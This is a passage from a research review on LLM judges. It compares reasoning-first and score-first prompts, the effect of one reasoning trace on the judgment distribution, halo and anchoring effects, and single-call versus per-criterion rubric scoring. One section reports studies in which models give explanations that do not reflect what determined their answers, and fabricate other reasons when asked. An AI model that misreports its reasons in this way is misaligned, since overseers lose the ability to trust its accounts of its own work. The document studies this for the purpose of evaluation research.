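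*LLM as a Scorer* (Chen, Chu and Nakayama, 2024) measured how much a score changes depending on whether the judge writes its reasons or its score first. Four OpenAI models rated 25 sets of dialogues written by a language model, each with faults such as repetition or contradiction. They rated every set from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems), ten times under each of six output instructions. When the prompt asked for a JSON object, gpt-4-0613 averaged 5.34 with the reasons first and 3.26 with the score first, although its reasons were similar. Reasoning first therefore made this judge harsher. The two GPT-3.5 models generally shifted the same way, but gpt-4-1106 did not (7.54 with reasons first, 7.69 with the score first).

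Asking for reasons can change a score even when the model writes them after the score. In the same JSON format, gpt-4-1106 averaged 6.74 when the prompt asked for a score alone and 7.69 when it asked for a score followed by reasons. The model read the instruction to "point out the issues" before scoring, which may have made it look harder for faults. Comparing a score-only prompt with a reasons-first prompt therefore measures the combined effect of the instruction and the written reasons. Reversing the order of score and reasons under the same instruction comes closer to isolating the effect of the written reasons.

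Chen and colleagues concluded that reasoning first gives more comprehensive evaluations, but they measured only a change in the score. They had no human ratings to compare it with, so the 5.34 may be more accurate than the 3.26 or just more severe.

Other researchers have compared the orders against human grades:

- Stahl, Nehring and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring LLM Prompting Strategies for Joint Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation*, prompted Mistral-7B to score school essays that two human raters had already marked.
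- Do, Ryu and Lee (2025), in *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring*, used the same essay collection to train T5-large, a much smaller model, to write a score and a one-sentence rationale for each trait, such as organization.
- Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BoRP*, prompted three Qwen models to rate 700 conversations from a live chat service on a scale from 1 to 5, which experts had also done.

The essay studies used quadratic weighted kappa, and Sun and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha. Both measures correct for chance agreement and penalize large disagreements more than small ones. The figures can be compared within a row but not between studies.

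| Judge | Score alone | Score, then reasons | Reasons, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (Stahl and colleagues) | 0.529 | 0.513 | 0.533 |
| T5-large, trained (Do and colleagues) | 0.664 | 0.711 | 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (Sun and colleagues) | 0.565 | 0.564 | 0.245 |
| Qwen3-14B (Sun and colleagues) | 0.620 | 0.587 | 0.577 |
| Qwen3-Max (Sun and colleagues) | 0.697 | 0.733 | 0.690 |

Reasoning first came out ahead only for Mistral-7B, and there the score-only prompt came within 0.004 of the best result, even though it gave the range of possible scores but no rubric. Stahl and colleagues also tried something close to single-pass staged judging, with a prompt that told the model to analyze the essay against the rubric, write feedback for the pupil, and then give the score. This also reached 0.533, so the ordered steps did no better than simply asking for an explanation before the score.

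The result for T5-large may reflect how Do and colleagues made their training data. A larger model wrote the rationales after seeing the human scores, so each rationale justified a known score. A model that writes such a rationale first has to justify a score it hasn't chosen yet. T5-large also did better when trained to write rationales after its scores than when trained to give scores alone. Those rationales came too late to affect the scores during grading, but they could affect what the model learned in training.

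The fall to 0.245 for Qwen2.5-14B is the largest effect in the table. Its ordinary correlation with the experts fell much less, from 0.582 with the score alone to 0.476 with reasons first. Correlation ignores a constant offset, so much of the damage probably came from a shifted or distorted scale, and less from worse ranking of the conversations. Qwen3-Max's 0.733 comes from the prompt in which the score preceded the reasons, so the written reasons can't have produced it, although Sun and colleagues interpret it as a sign that stronger models benefit from explicit reasoning. The prompt's wording or chance could explain the figure.

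All three Qwen judges had to give their rationale in one concise sentence, far less than a staged prompt asks for. An explanation that short may commit a judge to a view without leaving room to check it. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports a similar result for another brief format. Its judge, OLMo2-32B, agreed better with human annotators when the prompt asked for the score before the explanation. Stopping after the score also cut each judgment from about 150 tokens to 10.

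Some judges do gain from reasoning first. In *ELMES+* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), four models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded tutoring dialogues that 11 education experts had also graded on a five-point scale. Requiring an analysis before the score improved GPT-4.1's alignment with the experts by 0.992 but made only a marginal difference for other judges. It also reduced the variance of the scores, whether or not they moved closer to the experts' scores.

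### How one line of reasoning narrows the distribution

The probabilities that a judge assigns to the possible scores are its judgment distribution. For a judge that reasons first, the full distribution is

p(score | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) p(score | x, r)

where the sum runs over every trace, or piece of written reasoning, that the judge might produce. A single response contains one trace. If a program reads the score probabilities after that trace, it gets p(score | x, r) for one r, and every other term of the sum is missing.

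Suppose that on half of its runs the judge of the ice answer notices the false sentence and gives a 2, and on the other half it misses the sentence and gives a 3. The full distribution is split evenly between 2 and 3. But after either trace, the judge puts nearly all its probability on one number and appears certain. The standard decomposition of variance shows where the uncertainty went:

Var(score | x) = average over r of Var(score | x, r) + variance over r of the mean score given r

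Here the average variance within a trace is about zero, and the variance between traces is 0.25. A single response can show only the variance within its own trace, so a judge can look confident after reasoning and still give a different score on the next run. Sampling several traces and voting recovers some of what a single trace misses.

The spread of the distribution matters because it can separate responses that would otherwise tie. Take two responses with these probabilities:

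| Score | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 3 | 3.70 |
| Response B | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0 | 3 | 2.75 |

A judge that prints its most likely score gives both responses a 3. G-Eval uses the mean, which puts A almost a full point ahead. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues more generally that choosing the most likely score gives many different distributions the same number, while the mean keeps more of the information.

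Now suppose the judge first writes a short explanation for each response, and both explanations lead toward a 3. A's probabilities become 0.95 for a score of 3, 0.04 for a 4 and 0.01 for a 5, and B's become 0.04 for a 2, 0.95 for a 3 and 0.01 for a 4. The means are 3.06 and 2.97, so the gap shrinks from 0.95 to 0.09. A slightly different explanation of either response could reverse the order.

### Accuracy with and without a brief explanation

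Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether this loss of spread makes judges less accurate. They used four judges from the 2024 generation of models: GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, which was trained for grading. They ran each judge with two prompts, one asking for a brief explanation before the judgment and one asking for the judgment alone. Neither prompt contained named stages, so the experiment tests short free reasoning and not single-pass staged judging.

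Wang and colleagues tested the judges in three formats. In pointwise scoring, the judges rated each response from 1 to 9 in its own prompt. In pairwise scoring, they rated both responses in one prompt, and in pairwise ranking they only named the better one. Both pairwise formats presented each pair in both orders, and the results were averaged. The test items were the RewardBench pairs and the 1,132 MT-Bench pairs on which human graders were unanimous. A judge earned one point for choosing the response that people preferred and half a point for a tie.

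The explanations narrowed the distribution in every case that Wang and colleagues report. With the scale reduced to run from 0 to 1, the average standard deviations were:

| Judge and format | RewardBench, with explanation | RewardBench, without | MT-Bench, with explanation | MT-Bench, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, pointwise scoring | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.041 | 0.116 |
| GPT-4o, pairwise scoring | 0.042 | 0.066 | 0.038 | 0.064 |
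| GPT-4o, pairwise ranking | 0.002 | 0.065 | 0.012 | 0.114 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pointwise scoring | 0.060 | 0.101 | 0.068 | 0.093 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise scoring | 0.054 | 0.106 | 0.047 | 0.092 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise ranking | 0.215 | 0.318 | 0.186 | 0.331 |

Writing the reasoning first reduced GPT-4o's spread in pointwise scoring on RewardBench from about 0.8 points to 0.3 on the original nine-point scale. When GPT-4o ranked pairs after writing an explanation, nearly every verdict had a probability close to 1.

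In the two scoring formats, judges whose mean scores Wang and colleagues used were more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. The size of the gain depended on the judge and on how the program read the score. These are the pointwise accuracies on RewardBench:

| Judge and reading of the score | With explanation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most likely score | 85.1% | 84.0% |
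| GPT-4o, mean score | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, most likely score | 69.6% | 72.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mean score | 72.7% | 79.3% |

Llama-3.1-8B gained 6.6 points from dropping the explanation when the program took the mean, but only 2.6 when it took the most likely score. Averaged over all four judges, the gains were 6.5 and 1.4 points. Almost all of the 6.5-point gain came from the three small models, since GPT-4o gained just 0.6 points. On this evidence, a developer who uses a strong judge and reads only the number it prints has little reason to remove the explanation, because GPT-4o did slightly better with it in that setting.

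The mean beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons, apparently because it breaks ties. Without explanations, the most likely scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. On those pairs, the mean was higher for the right response 72% and 69% of the time. Because a tie counts as half correct, breaking ties this well adds about 3.7 percentage points of accuracy for GPT-4o and 6.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, which is nearly all of the mean's 4.0-point and 7.1-point advantages. The advantage will be smaller for a judge that marks single answers as pass or fail, because there are no ties to break.

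More recently, *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found that scores computed from the whole distribution usually beat the single printed score, though the best range of scores varied between judges and datasets.

In pairwise ranking, by contrast, the small judges often needed the explanation. Without it, Prometheus-2-7B fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench, well below the 50% expected from guessing. On RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.2% to 68.6%, while GPT-4o rose from 88.6% to 90.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two responses is harder for a model, so reasoning helps small judges more than the loss of spread hurts them. Having the judge score both responses in one prompt removed most of this need, and Prometheus-2-7B then reached 80.9% on MT-Bench without any explanation. Wang and colleagues point out that the two scores can serve as an intermediate step toward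 the comparison.

A narrow distribution is a fault only when it is narrow around the wrong score. A judge that has checked a sum and found an error should produce a narrow distribution. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same sharpening improved numerical reasoning. Yet even on RewardBench's reasoning items, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy with mean scores was 70.2% with a brief explanation and 81.9% without one. Asking a judge to explain its judgment briefly does not make it solve the problem, whereas the solve-first prompt that helped GPT-4 with mathematics in 2023 did.

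What the judge writes first may therefore matter more than whether it writes anything. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had judges compare every pair among six answers to each of 650 questions, in both orders. Prompting judges to generate their own rubric reduced disagreement between the two orders by 16.1%. It also reduced contradictions across a set of answers, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, by 11.0%. Feng and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to judges applying different standards to different pairs, which an explicit rubric would limit. A stage that restates the standard might do the same in a single-pass prompt, but these figures measure consistency, not agreement with people.

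### Whether the stated reasons decide the score

Written reasoning affects scores, because reversing the order of reasons and score changed the results for several judges. But the reasoning can change a score without describing what changed it. Researchers call an explanation faithful when the reasons it gives are the ones that determined the answer.

The most direct way to test this is to interfere with the trace and let the judge continue. For the staged response about ice, a tester could do this in three ways:

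- **Truncate it.** Stop the judge after the evidence stage and force a score. If the score is already 2 on nearly every run, the later stages rarely affect it.
- **Alter it.** Change the finding on false statements from "not met" to "met". If the score rises to 3, the judge relies on that finding.
- **Replace it.** Substitute filler of the same length, or the analysis of another pupil's answer. If the scores stay the same, the judge did not need the content of its analysis.

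If a tester alters a finding and the score does not change, the score may not depend on that finding, or the judge may have corrected the planted error during the weighing stage. The tester has to read the rest of the response to tell which happened.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) used this kind of intervention on general models, not on judges. It inserted a hint into a model's reasoning, checked whether an expected item disappeared from the answer, and asked the model why it had left the item out. It then classified each reply as disclosing the hint's influence, fabricating another reason or evading the question. As the title indicates, the inserted reasoning changed answers, but the models did not acknowledge its influence. A judge's later explanation of its score is therefore poor evidence of what led to that score.

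A judge may also have a verdict before it writes a word. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, edited the internal activations of 41 open models while they compared pairs of responses without writing reasons. An edit at a median of 58% of the way through the network could flip the verdict, but a tool for reading the verdict from the activations typically could not find it until 91%. If a judge already leans one way when it starts its analysis, it may write reasons that fit. GPT-4 appeared to do this in the book-price example, where it named the winner before doing the arithmetic. For rubric scoring of a single answer, however, the decision formed only in the last tenth of the network.

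The same experiments showed that a judge's verdict can fail to reflect information in the model's activations. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, the verdicts of 50 judges matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, while a small classifier trained on their activations reached 84.6%. Much of that accuracy came from surface features, since always choosing the shorter response would have scored 79.9%, but the classifier still reached 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features. Mukherjee and Sitaram caution that a judge does not necessarily use the information in its activations, and the same caution applies to the reasons it writes. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) found that judges sometimes mentioned a response's citations and then declared a tie, so a feature can appear in a judge's reasons without deciding its verdict.

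In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) left the trace alone and changed irrelevant information around the texts. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared two summaries, which in most tests were paraphrases written by the same model. The researchers labeled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as that of an older summarizing program, then swapped the labels. Even when the verdict stayed the same, the explanation changed substantially. About 43% of these explanations leaned toward the false label for Mistral-7B, compared with at most about 10% for three of the other judges. The prompt put the verdict before the explanation, so the explanations could not have caused the verdicts. Because the explanations also changed with the labels, they are weak evidence of what did cause the verdicts.

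Tapwal and colleagues then tried to tie the score to evidence. In their "Proof-Before-Preference" method, the judge first writes notes on each criterion with exact quotations and gives no verdict. The program locks the notes, the judge scores each summary from them alone, and the scores determine the ranking. They compared this method with a plain prompt and with one that named four criteria. In one test, they showed the judge false labels, revealed the true ones after the verdict, and counted how often the judge changed its verdict. In another, they padded one summary with redundant text.

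| Prompt | Verdicts changed after the true labels appeared | Shift toward the padded summary |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76–85% | 4–11 percentage points |
| Four named criteria | 76–82% | 9–14 percentage points |
| Locked evidence | 5–22% | 0–2 percentage points |

Naming the criteria in the prompt did not help, and it made the judges more vulnerable to padding. Tapwal and colleagues call this prompt a structured chain of thought, but their published output format puts the verdict before the explanation. Their result therefore shows the effect of listing criteria in the instructions, not of having the judge complete stages before deciding.

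The judges did much better with the locked notes, but they also declared more ties. A tie is the right verdict for two paraphrases but might be wrong for summaries that differ slightly in quality, and the study has no human grades to check this. The method also changes two things at once, since the judge must quote evidence before it scores and works over three turns. Testing a single-pass prompt that requires the same quoted notes before the score would show how much of the improvement depends on the extra turns.

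## Scoring several criteria in one response or in separate calls

The staged prompt for the ice answer makes the judge rule on three criteria in one response, so each ruling can depend on the ones before it. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the rulings and x is the prompt, the judge draws them one after another from

P(s₁ | x), P(s₂ | x, s₁), P(s₃ | x, s₁, s₂)

In separate-call judging, each criterion has its own prompt, and the judge draws the rulings from

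P(s₁ | x₁), P(s₂ | x₂), P(s₃ | x₃)

Separate calls stop a mistake on one criterion from spreading to the next, but they also leave the judge without findings from earlier criteria that it could have used. Experimental results conflict on which effect is larger.

### How one score influences the next

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found that when an LLM scored several criteria in one response, the scores were far too similar. They used SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries that experts had rated for coherence (how well the sentences fit together), consistency (whether the facts match the article), fluency and relevance. When GPT-4 scored all four in that order, its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979. The human scores had a correlation of only 0.315, since a badly organized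 summary can still have its facts right.

The high correlation doesn't prove that the first score caused the second, because both scores may reflect GPT-4's overall judgment of each summary. To test for anchoring, Stureborg and colleagues moved coherence to each of the four positions in the output and measured how well GPT-3.5-Turbo's coherence scores agreed with the experts' scores.

| Place of coherence in the output | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
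|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts (Kendall's τ) | 0.400 | 0.391 | 0.359 | 0.368 |

Kendall's τ is 1 when the judge orders every pair of summaries as the experts do and 0 when the two rankings are unrelated. Scoring a criterion first resembles scoring it in a separate call, because no other score comes before it. If ties are ignored, the drop from 0.400 to 0.359 means that the judge ordered about 68% of pairs as the experts did, instead of 70%. This loss is small and doesn't grow steadily, since agreement was slightly higher in the fourth position than in the third. Both models date from 2023. The standard prompt asked for a score before a rationale, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly a judge anchors when it analyzes each criterion before scoring it.

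More recent work suggests that order effects are common. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied the order of the criteria in prompts for judging stories (six criteria) and news summaries (four). A criterion's position had a statistically significant effect on its score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. A significant effect is consistent but may still be small. Anchoring is only one possible cause, since a judge may also treat the first criterion as the most important.

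### Overall impressions and skipped items

A halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression of a piece of work influences the scores for its separate qualities. For example, an essay with elegant sentences may get high marks for its argument too. Unlike anchoring, a halo effect does not need an earlier score, so it can also occur in separate calls, where the judge still reads the whole essay each time.

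Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo effects on 977 practice essays for Brazil's national high-school exam. Twelve models scored five competencies per essay in one response. Good writers tend to do well on all five, so some correlation between the scores is legitimate. To account for this, Sunkavalli used a statistical model to predict each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency, and measured the correlation between the prediction errors. When six of the cheaper judges scored each competency in a separate call, the median of this correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved.

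The benefit is modest for a total score. If the leftovers are pure error and equally large for all five competencies, the variance of the total's error is proportional to 5 + 20ρ, where ρ is the leftover correlation and 20 is the number of ordered pairs of different competencies. That sum falls from 11.2 to 8.2, which reduces the typical error by about 14%. The benefit is greater for a teacher who wants to know which skill a pupil should practice, because a halo hides the differences between skills.

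Removing the halo may not bring a judge closer to human grades, because people show halos too. The human scores for the Brazilian essays had a leftover correlation of 0.48. On two sets of English-language essays, Sunkavalli analyzed judges and trained raters together. The judges' median was 0.19 on one set and 0.37 on the other, while the human raters ranged from 0.36 to 0.59. Sunkavalli still considers the comparison with people unresolved, because the figures depend heavily on how the analysis is set up.

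A judge with a long rubric may also skip a criterion, though recent models rarely do. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judge 1,021 texts in both arrangements. With the whole rubric in one request, Luna and Gemini returned a verdict on every criterion. Five of DeepSeek's requests failed, and across the rest it left out one criterion and repeated another.

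However, the judges reasoned less than they did in separate calls. Luna's total reasoning was about half as long, and the other two judges' was about a third shorter. Some of this reduction is harmless, since the judge has to work out what the text means only once, but each criterion may also get less attention.

### What separate calls lose

A judge that scores each criterion in a separate call can still see the whole answer, but not the rest of the rubric or its other findings. In the ice example, it could deduct a point in each of two calls for the same false sentence and have no way to notice the double penalty. In a single response, the judge can notice it in the weighing stage.

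Overlapping criteria make this more likely. An essay rubric may have one scale for vocabulary and another for phraseology (how a writer combines words). A judge that sees both scales can assign an awkward phrase to one of them, but if each scale is scored in a separate call, the same phrase may lower both scores.

A judge can also apply different standards when it scores each criterion in a separate call. If a rubric uses five levels for every criterion, a judge that scores all the criteria together can check that a 3 for grammar is about as good as a 3 for organization. In separate calls, it has to decide what a 3 means each time. This matters little for a criterion such as "mentions the year 1969", which an answer either meets or fails.

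### One item per call or the whole rubric at once

The strongest evidence for separate calls comes from Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026). Their benchmark, *RUBRICEVAL*, contains 3,486 yes-or-no judgments on whether a response meets one requirement of an instruction. On a sample of these judgments, they varied the number per call and whether the judge gave reasons before its verdict. The table shows balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on met and unmet requirements, so guessing scores 50%.

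| Arrangement | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole checklist, verdicts only | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| Whole checklist, reasons first | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| One item per call, verdict only | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| One item per call, reasons first | 77.4% | 82.2% |

The design crosses the two factors, so it shows the effect of each. Writing reasons added 6.7 to 9.0 points, and scoring the items in separate calls added 7.5 to 12.1. The two gains are roughly additive, so on these items separate calls did more than give the judge room to reason.

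The way Pan and colleagues built the benchmark exaggerates this advantage, however. They selected and labeled the items in three steps:

1. Four judges, including GPT-4.1, marked each whole checklist in one response. The researchers dropped every item on which all four agreed.
2. The same four judges marked the remaining items one at a time, with reasons. Where they now agreed, their shared verdict became the label, and the item joined the Easy subset.
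3. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the judges' reasons for the items still in dispute. Where the two gave the same verdict, it became the label, and the item joined the Hard subset. The researchers dropped the rest.

Every item in the benchmark had therefore already divided judges that were working through a whole checklist. On the Easy subset, GPT-4.1's own item-by-item verdicts also helped to set the labels, so a high score there partly measures its agreement with itself. The Hard subset is fairer, because the four judges had disagreed in both arrangements. With reasons first, the results were:

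| Subset | Qwen2.5-32B, whole checklist | Qwen2.5-32B, one item | GPT-4.1, whole checklist | GPT-4.1, one item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77.2% | 88.0% | 79.8% | 95.7% |
| Hard | 57.6% | 62.8% | 59.0% | 63.2% |

The advantage of separate calls shrinks from 10.8 and 16.0 points on the Easy subset to 5.2 and 4.2 on the Hard subset. On the Hard subset, scoring the whole checklist in one response did better than separate calls in three of the eight combinations of judge and instruction type. Two people who checked 160 of the benchmark's labels agreed with 85% of them, so wrong labels could also affect the small gaps on the Hard subset.

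Rao and Callison-Burch compared the two arrangements on 5,003 judgments from nine panels, or sets of texts with human labels. Two panels use yes-or-no criteria, for chemistry answers and health advice. The other seven mostly use graded levels, for essays, dialogues and chatbot replies. Both arrangements used the same criterion wording, order of answer options and model settings, and the judges always gave a verdict with an explanation. The figures are the percentage points of accuracy the judges gained by reading the whole rubric at once.

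| Judge | ELLIPSE essays | Other eight panels together | All nine panels together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +5.9 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +6.1 | −0.7 | +1.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −1.5 | +1.2 | +0.3 |

Comparing the two methods for three judges on nine panels gave 27 differences in accuracy. Scoring the whole rubric in one response did better in 13, separate calls did better in 11, and 3 were ties. Only two differences remained significant after the main correction for the number of tests, and both were gains for the whole rubric, by Luna and Gemini on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English. The largest gains for separate calls, 5.3 points for Luna on long answers to questions and 4.5 for Gemini on chatbot replies, were not significant after that correction.

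Separate calls might lose a lot on the learner essays, because these are scored on six overlapping traits on a graded scale. All three judges were harsher than the human raters. Luna placed essays 1.28 levels too low on average when it scored one trait per call and 1.05 levels too low when it scored the whole rubric at once. With the whole rubric, its accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax and from 12.0% to 26.0% on vocabulary, but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion. A judge that looks only for vocabulary faults may count too many of them, which would fit most of these changes. However, the experiment did not test this explanation, and DeepSeek did not gain from the whole rubric, which counts against it.

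Although accuracy was similar, switching arrangements changed 24.3% of Luna's verdicts, 11.6% of Gemini's and 22.6% of DeepSeek's. Some of that is ordinary variation between runs. When Rao and Callison-Burch repeated identical whole-rubric requests for about a tenth of the texts, 13.8%, 7.4% and 12.1% of the verdicts changed. On those texts, switching arrangements changed more verdicts than repeating the request did, by 9.5, 3.5 and 10.3 percentage points. The eight days between the two sets of runs may explain part of this difference, because a provider can update a model in that time. But the arrangement probably changed many verdicts, about as often for the worse as for the better.

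Neither arrangement was clearly more consistent from run to run. Luna's verdicts matched 86.2% of the time across repeated whole-rubric requests and 83.6% across repeated separate calls on the same texts. The figures were 92.6% and 97.0% for Gemini, and 87.9% and 80.4% for DeepSeek, though the separate-call runs were eight days apart.

Separate calls needed 4.9 times as many requests as single responses, but cost only 1.82 times as much for Luna, 1.79 times for Gemini and 1.23 times for DeepSeek. Most of the cost comes from the text the judges write, including their reasoning, and they write some for every criterion either way. Luna's provider also charged less for the instructions that each request repeated. Without that discount, Luna's cost ratio would have been 2.36. DeepSeek's ratio was low partly because the companies serving the model changed, and at list prices it would have been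 1.56. The ratio tends to rise with the number of criteria. For Gemini, it was 1.33 on a panel with two criteria per text and 2.47 on one with ten.

### When the parts have to add up to a grade

Many graders need to give one overall grade instead of a list of verdicts. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), Dev, Paskov and colleagues at the research organization RAND compared several ways of producing one, using five models from 2024 and 2025. In the simplest, the judge read the full rubric and gave a grade in one call. For tasks with a list of required elements, a second method checked each element in a separate call and added up the yes-or-no results. For tasks with a more subjective rubric, a third method called criteria decomposition used another model, o4-mini, to break the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria.

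The table gives the average distance from the experts' grade as a share of the scale, so lower is better. In each cell, the first figure is for the single rubric and the second for the alternative.

| Judge | School essays (decomposition) | Harmful chatbot responses (decomposition) | Biology answers (separate items) | DNA-ordering tasks (separate items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 / 0.136 | 0.098 / 0.235 | 0.120 / 0.144 | 0.038 / 0.086 |
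| GPT-4o | 0.119 / 0.155 | 0.105 / 0.196 | 0.131 / 0.146 | 0.045 / 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 / 0.142 | 0.114 / 0.218 | 0.152 / 0.136 | 0.041 / 0.086 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 / 0.167 | 0.146 / 0.251 | 0.175 / 0.148 | 0.105 / 0.131 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 / 0.180 | 0.133 / 0.387 | 0.263 / 0.155 | 0.060 / 0.081 |

Decomposition had a larger error in all ten comparisons, but it changed much more than the number of criteria. A model wrote the new criteria, and an optimizer chose their weights using 85 examples that models had also written and graded. Dev and colleagues suspect that the method fitted those examples too closely. The result is a good reason to check any rubric a model has rewritten against human grades, but it provides little evidence about scoring an existing rubric's criteria in separate calls.

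The separate-item method is a better test of that question, and its results are mixed. On the biology answers, whose lists ran from 1 to 22 elements, the three smaller models did better with separate calls and the two larger ones did better with the single rubric. There were only 48 answers, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The exception is Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose error fell from 0.263 to 0.155. On the DNA-ordering tasks, where an AI agent had to obtain a DNA sequence through a supplier's software, all five models did better with the single rubric.

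RAND's headline result is that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points. This figure compares the five models with weaker judges, GPT-4.1 nano and an older model trained for grading. Those judges also used a single rubric, so the figure does not measure the advantage of a single rubric over separate calls.

Adding up scores for separate elements can produce errors that aren't visible in any single verdict. Suppose a judge is slightly lenient and passes each of 20 elements five percentage points too often. The total will be one point too high on average, and repeating the calls will not correct it. A sum can also be the wrong way to combine the scores. If instructions for a crime are dangerous only when they are relevant, specific and usable, a vague response may meet one condition and pose no danger, yet an equally weighted sum would give it a third of the maximum. A judge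 that gives one overall grade can take such conditions into account.

### Why the results differ

Neither the type nor the number of criteria explains the disagreement by itself. RUBRICEVAL uses yes-or-no checks, for which separate calls should lose little. But on Rao and Callison-Burch's two yes-or-no panels, reading the whole rubric changed accuracy by −0.9 to +2.2 points, and none of the six changes was significant. The number of criteria is also similar, since the checklists behind RUBRICEVAL average 4.8 items and the rubrics in the nine panels average 4.9 criteria per text.

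The selection of items probably explains more. Pan and colleagues started with 20,685 items and kept about 17%, all of them items on which the judges had disagreed. If both arrangements do equally well on the remaining 83%, an advantage of 7.5 to 11.7 points on the selected items becomes about 1.3 to 2.0 points on the full set. This estimate is rough because the researchers also dropped some disputed items. But that difference is similar to the margin of error in Rao and Callison-Burch's pooled results, so the two experiments may not conflict much.

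Model strength may explain some of the rest. In the RAND study, only the smaller models did better with separate items, and Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle to handle many criteria in one prompt. The two judges in the RUBRICEVAL comparison wrote reasons only when the prompt asked for them. Luna, Gemini and DeepSeek reason before they answer, which may let them take the criteria one at a time within a single response. To test this, researchers would have to run the same model in both arrangements, with and without that reasoning.

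Some of the panels may also be too noisy to show a difference. On the chatbot replies, always giving the same answer would be right 60.0% of the time, while the three judges were right between 39.2% and 54.6% of the time with separate calls. On the long answers to questions, knowing only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer was enough to predict 68.1% of the labels. If labels depend so heavily on something other than the stated criterion, a better way of applying the criterion may not raise accuracy.

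### Judges that write no reasoning

Rao and Callison-Burch also tested two classifiers that write no text, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. Each reads a whole rubric in one request and returns a probability for each permitted answer. Compared with the three LLM judges working one criterion at a time, Jev was significantly more accurate in 4 of 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in 4. The Decider was significantly more accurate in 8 and significantly less accurate in 5. The results were similar when the LLM judges read whole rubrics. Across both arrangements, the LLM judges cost between 16 and 357 times as much as the classifiers.

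This result shows that a judge can match much more expensive ones on many rubrics without written stages or separate calls. It doesn't show that reasoning is useless to a judge, because the classifiers are different models with different training, and no LLM judge ran with its reasoning turned off. The Decider's training data also included human labels from the source of one panel.

More reasoning did not help the LLM judges much either. At a high effort setting, with one criterion per call, Gemini wrote 2.8 times as much text as in its main run, and Luna 1.45 times as much. No judge's accuracy over the nine panels changed by more than 0.5 points. The only gain that remained significant after correction was 2.5 points for Gemini on the learner essays. The high setting was not tried with whole rubrics, where extra reasoning might help more.

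The errors may explain why extra work had so little effect. On the graded panels, Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev's 84 most confident wrong answers with the LLM judges' verdicts on the same items. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. One possible explanation, which the researchers call exploratory, is that the human raters followed conventions missing from the rubric text. If so, splitting the rubric into separate calls would not help, because every call would lack the same information.

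Shared errors also limit pipelines that combine the two kinds of judge. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated one in which a classifier answers first and passes uncertain cases to an LLM judge. With the three main LLM judges, the pipeline beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when they chose the cutoff using the test data. The pipeline's main benefit was lower cost.

### Remedies within one response

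Asking for reasons before each verdict is the best-supported way to improve a judge that scores a whole checklist in one response. In the RUBRICEVAL comparison, it added 9.0 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 7.0 for GPT-4.1 without any extra calls. Qwen2.5-32B gained slightly less from separate calls without reasons. A staged prompt can require reasons by giving every criterion its own field for evidence and a reason, as the ice prompt does.

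Averaging scores over several orders of the criteria can cancel position effects if each criterion appears equally often in each position. For four criteria, this takes at least four responses, as many as separate calls would need. A fair test would compare the rotated orders with the same number of responses in a fixed order. Another option, which needs only one response, is to put the most important criterion first. GPT-3.5-Turbo's coherence scores agreed best with the experts' when coherence was in that position.

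The judge could also write its findings on every criterion before giving any scores. The scores then couldn't influence the analysis, although an unfavorable finding on one criterion could still affect the analysis of later ones, and earlier scores could still affect later scores. The closest test of this approach is the locked-evidence method of Tapwal and colleagues, which used three turns instead of a single response. Delaying the scores would change little on a yes-or-no checklist, because each finding is already a verdict.

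## What earlier turns do to a judge

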